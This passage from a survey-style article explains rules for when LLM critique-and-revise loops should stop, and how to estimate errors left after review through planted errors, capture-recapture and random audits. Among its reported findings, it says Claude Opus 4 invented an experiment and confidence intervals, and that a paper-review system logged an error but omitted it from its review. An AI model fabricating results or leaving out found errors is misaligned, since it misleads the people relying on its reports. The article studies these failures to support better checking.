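The critic gives each draft eight verdicts, and VRR-Guard keeps the first draft unless a later one gets at least five more clean verdicts. Later drafts must then beat the new one by the same margin. A draft with four clean verdicts can't be replaced, because another draft would need nine. The rule is therefore close to never revising, except for drafts that the critic nearly always rejects.

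Across seven settings, VRR-Guard never finished more than two points below the first drafts, and it avoided the collapse with Llama. When revision was useful, VRR-Guard gained 7 points, about half the gain from five forced rounds. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five after trying values from zero to eight on the same settings, so these results are slightly optimistic.

A margin protects against verdicts that vary by chance, but much less against a revision with a hidden error, which could receive eight clean verdicts. In the main experiment, 24% of the revisions that made a correct draft wrong got a majority of clean verdicts.

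### Keeping the earlier draft as an option

For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay or plan, a loop can also compare drafts. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) describes a method that produces three versions in each round: the current draft unchanged, a revision, and a combination of the two. Three judges, each in a fresh context, rank the versions without knowing which is which. Ties go to the current draft, and the loop stops when that draft wins twice in a row.

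SHL0MS and Hermes Agent chose to stop the loop after a draft won twice, based on an examination of 17 runs. In 94% of the runs, a later version would have replaced a draft that had won once. When they required three wins in a row, 24% of the runs never stopped.

Autoreason helped a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, a great deal. On three writing tasks, a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges gave Autoreason's output the maximum score of 42. Haiku's first drafts averaged 33.7, and drafts from an ordinary loop of criticism and revision averaged 16.3. The ordinary loop deleted much of the content, in one case cutting a policy from 331 words to 137.

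The result reversed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. On an open-ended design task, the loop ran for 50 rounds without stopping because the judges nearly always preferred a new version, and it ranked last of five methods. Requiring a new version to win by two points made the loop stop after 15 rounds, but other revision methods still beat it easily. On a pitch limited to 500 words, the loop stopped after 10 rounds and ranked first. Keeping the old draft as an option may therefore work best when a new version can't win just by adding material.

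Language models judged all these writing tasks, so the scores measure which text the models preferred, not whether it was accurate. The paper also reports a four-point gain on programming problems, but those runs revised code using visible test results and had no competition between drafts.

When SHL0MS and Hermes Agent used the method on a draft of their own paper, comparing versions wasn't enough to ensure accuracy. Claude Opus 4 had invented an experiment and some confidence intervals, named the wrong models and misdescribed their roles. Once the critic had the experimental data, an outside check, it caught all four problems in the first round.

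### Fixed budgets and small edits

A fixed revision budget is the simplest way to avoid relying on the model to find no errors in its own work. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that Self-Refine's critic approved the first draft on most questions, so the loop usually ended after a single review. It also describes a version that must write at least three drafts, which prevents an early stop but forces changes to first drafts that were already right.

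Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) show in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* how much a reliable score improves the choice of a loop's budget. They had three models improve the speed and memory use of programs. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising steadily.

The rule stops revision when the score reaches a threshold that balances the expected improvement from another round against its cost. Because improvements shrink as the score rises, the same threshold works in every round. The rule beat fixed limits of one to six rounds for all three models, at each of four weightings of quality against cost.

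The score came from running the programs, and the system always kept the best version so far. Another round could therefore waste money but couldn't lower the score. A loop that uses its own critic's scores lacks this protection, because the highest score may go to the draft that the critic overrates most.

A loop can even stop without any score. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly revise the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most changes came in the first few rounds, and the paper suggests stopping when the edits become small, which avoids needless rewriting. But a model will also leave a false sentence alone if it doesn't detect the error, so text that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

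### Thresholds learned from occasional true labels

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a critic requiring few resources for most decisions and a reliable but resource-intensive check for the rest. The critic scores each answer. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends those in between to the reliable check.

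The system also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the resource-intensive check. Otherwise, the critic could give high scores to many wrong answers and the system would never detect the errors.

The system uses the checks to adjust its thresholds. Suppose the target is to accept at most 15% of wrong answers. The upper threshold rises by 0.85 of a step when a check finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and falls by 0.15 of a step when a check finds one that scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. If the system checks only one in ten of the answers it would otherwise accept, each of those checks moves the threshold ten times as far.

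On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step gave 44.2% accuracy with an average of 5.3 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. The adaptive thresholds gave 43.1% with 2.9 checks, and the lightweight critic alone gave 33.6%. The thresholds reduced checking less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the critic's scores were less decisive.

The method limits only the false acceptance rate, so on a hard task most of the accepted answers could be wrong. The limit applies to the average rate over all questions, so the rate for one type of question could be much higher.

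Another test suggests that the error limits may take a long time to become reliable. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) ran this method with two small critics on four datasets of 200 to 600 problems each. The target false acceptance rate was 20%, but the actual rates ranged from 26% to 84%. The original guarantee does allow for some error, and this allowance shrinks as the system encounters more wrong answers.

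Hajihashemi and Shen developed a version that chooses between the two critics and considers how many of five sampled answers agree. It met the target on all four datasets while using true labels in about 15% to 25% of rounds. But on two of the datasets, GPT-4o supplied the "true" labels, so any error it missed would count as a correct answer in both the learning and the reported results.

### Returning "no reliable answer"

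A draft may not be good enough to deliver even when another revision isn't worthwhile. In the billing example, VRR-Stop ends revision once a draft has a 29% chance of being correct, because this reviser does so much damage. A system therefore needs a separate threshold for delivery.

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, as in the earlier programming example, the system should return an answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. A first draft with five clean verdicts has a 75% chance, which is below that threshold, so the system should stop revising it and return "no reliable answer". This approach is called selective prediction and is older than language models.

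Withholding uncertain answers works only as well as the probability estimate. The wrong answer of 40 dollars had an estimated 81% chance of being correct, so it would have passed this test too. Withholding removes many visible errors but can miss hidden ones, which tend to come with high confidence.

### Planted errors

A user can also try to estimate how many errors remain after the critic finds no more. One method is to plant known errors and count how many the critic catches. Harlan Mills proposed this for computer programs in 1972.

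Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a long report. The critic finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are 80% of the real errors, so the report had 15 and the critic missed 3.

That assumption often fails when a model checks its own work. Tsui found that models corrected errors in a user's message far more often than the same errors in their own replies. If the critic in the example catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of its own, the 12 real errors it caught were out of 30, and 18 remain.

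The way people plant errors can also make them easier to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes changing a result in a paper's abstract from a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one while leaving the original figure in the results section. A critic can catch this by comparing the two passages. Comparison wouldn't reveal a wrong figure that a writer introduced early and used throughout, because the passages would agree.

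A poor result on planted errors is therefore more informative than a good one. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that review scientific papers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system caught only 27%. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review. Suppose half of a set of papers contain one such error, and a reviewer catches 27% of the errors and never raises a false alarm. When it finds no error in a paper, the chance that the paper contains one falls only from 50% to 42%.

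In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a model checked data that people had copied from research papers. It flagged only one of ten planted wrong dates. It missed all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped between rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support them. This was a small test of one model, but the results give users good reason not to rely on that model's approval.

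### Comparing what two reviewers find

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from estimating the size of animal populations. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then counts how many fish in a second catch have marks. Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections in 1992.

Suppose two reviewers check a report separately. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is

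20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so about 2 remain.

The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two language models, or two calls to one model, usually find the same easy errors, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a report has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of them are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 24 errors, with fewer than one still unfound, but on average about 16 remain.

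Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. In the first example, the report could have another 50 such errors and the estimate would still be 25. The estimate can also be too high when the reviewers have few findings in common because, for example, one mainly checks citations and the other mainly checks calculations. False complaints distort the count too, so someone has to confirm that the reported errors are real.

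With more than two reviewers, a user can look at how quickly the number of new errors they find declines. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) develops this approach for databases, extrapolating the decline to estimate how many errors an unlimited number of independent workers would find.

Such a projection can be badly wrong when one model does all the reviewing. In Song's tests, the first review found an average of 2.6 of the five planted errors, and the second found only about 0.35 more. If the number of new errors found kept falling by the same proportion with each review, the total would approach 3.0, which would mean that almost none remained after two reviews. About two of the five actually remained.

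### Random audits

A random audit can find errors that the critic never reports. After the loop accepts many items, someone checks a random sample of them against the truth. If the sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably low.

If a share *q* of accepted items is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *q* is just under 1%, so if an audit of 300 items finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised for medical studies in 1983. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 items without an error. If an audit of 300 finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

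The auditor must be able to recognise errors that the critic misses. If a human auditor catches only half of the errors in the sampled items, an audit that finds none puts the upper bound on the true error rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

An audit also applies only to the kind of work it sampled, so a new model or a harder set of tasks needs a new audit. Rao and colleagues found that answers that passed after several failed attempts were wrong more often, so it makes sense to sample them separately from answers that passed on the first attempt.

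Audits are least useful for a single piece of work or for work that takes an expert hours to check. An auditor can sample 300 factual claims from a long report, but the sample won't reveal an important objection the report leaves out.

A random audit measures the error rate but barely improves the work, while reviewing the most suspicious items can do both. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

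error rate before review × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of answers selected)

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and a person reviews the 30% with the worst scores. If these include 60% of the errors, the error rate among the other answers is 0.20 × 0.40/0.70, or 11%. A random 30% would include about 30% of the errors, so the rate among the rest would stay at about 20%. Using the formula requires the original error rate and the share of errors selected, and both require labelled data.

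### Which rules need labelled data?

| Rule or estimate | Labelled data it needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | None to run, some to choose a good number | Any error left when the rounds run out |
| Stop when edits become small | None | Errors the model leaves alone |
| Keep the old draft unless a new one clearly wins | None to run, some to choose the margin | Errors in a draft the judges prefer |
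| VRR-Stop | Up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts | Errors that usually get clean verdicts |
| Learned thresholds | True labels throughout the run | High-scoring errors within the permitted rate |
| Planted errors | Text with known errors | Errors harder to find than the planted ones |
| Capture-recapture | None, apart from confirming reported errors | Errors neither reviewer can see |
| Random audit | True labels for the sample | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |

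Labelled data is a limited outside check, because it brings in evidence that the writer and critic didn't produce. A few hundred labels are probably best used first on a random audit of accepted drafts. Calibrating VRR-Stop on 300 pairs means marking up to 600 drafts, and its estimate of the false acceptance rate can still be far too low. Marking 300 accepted drafts measures the remaining errors directly and shows which errors the critic missed.
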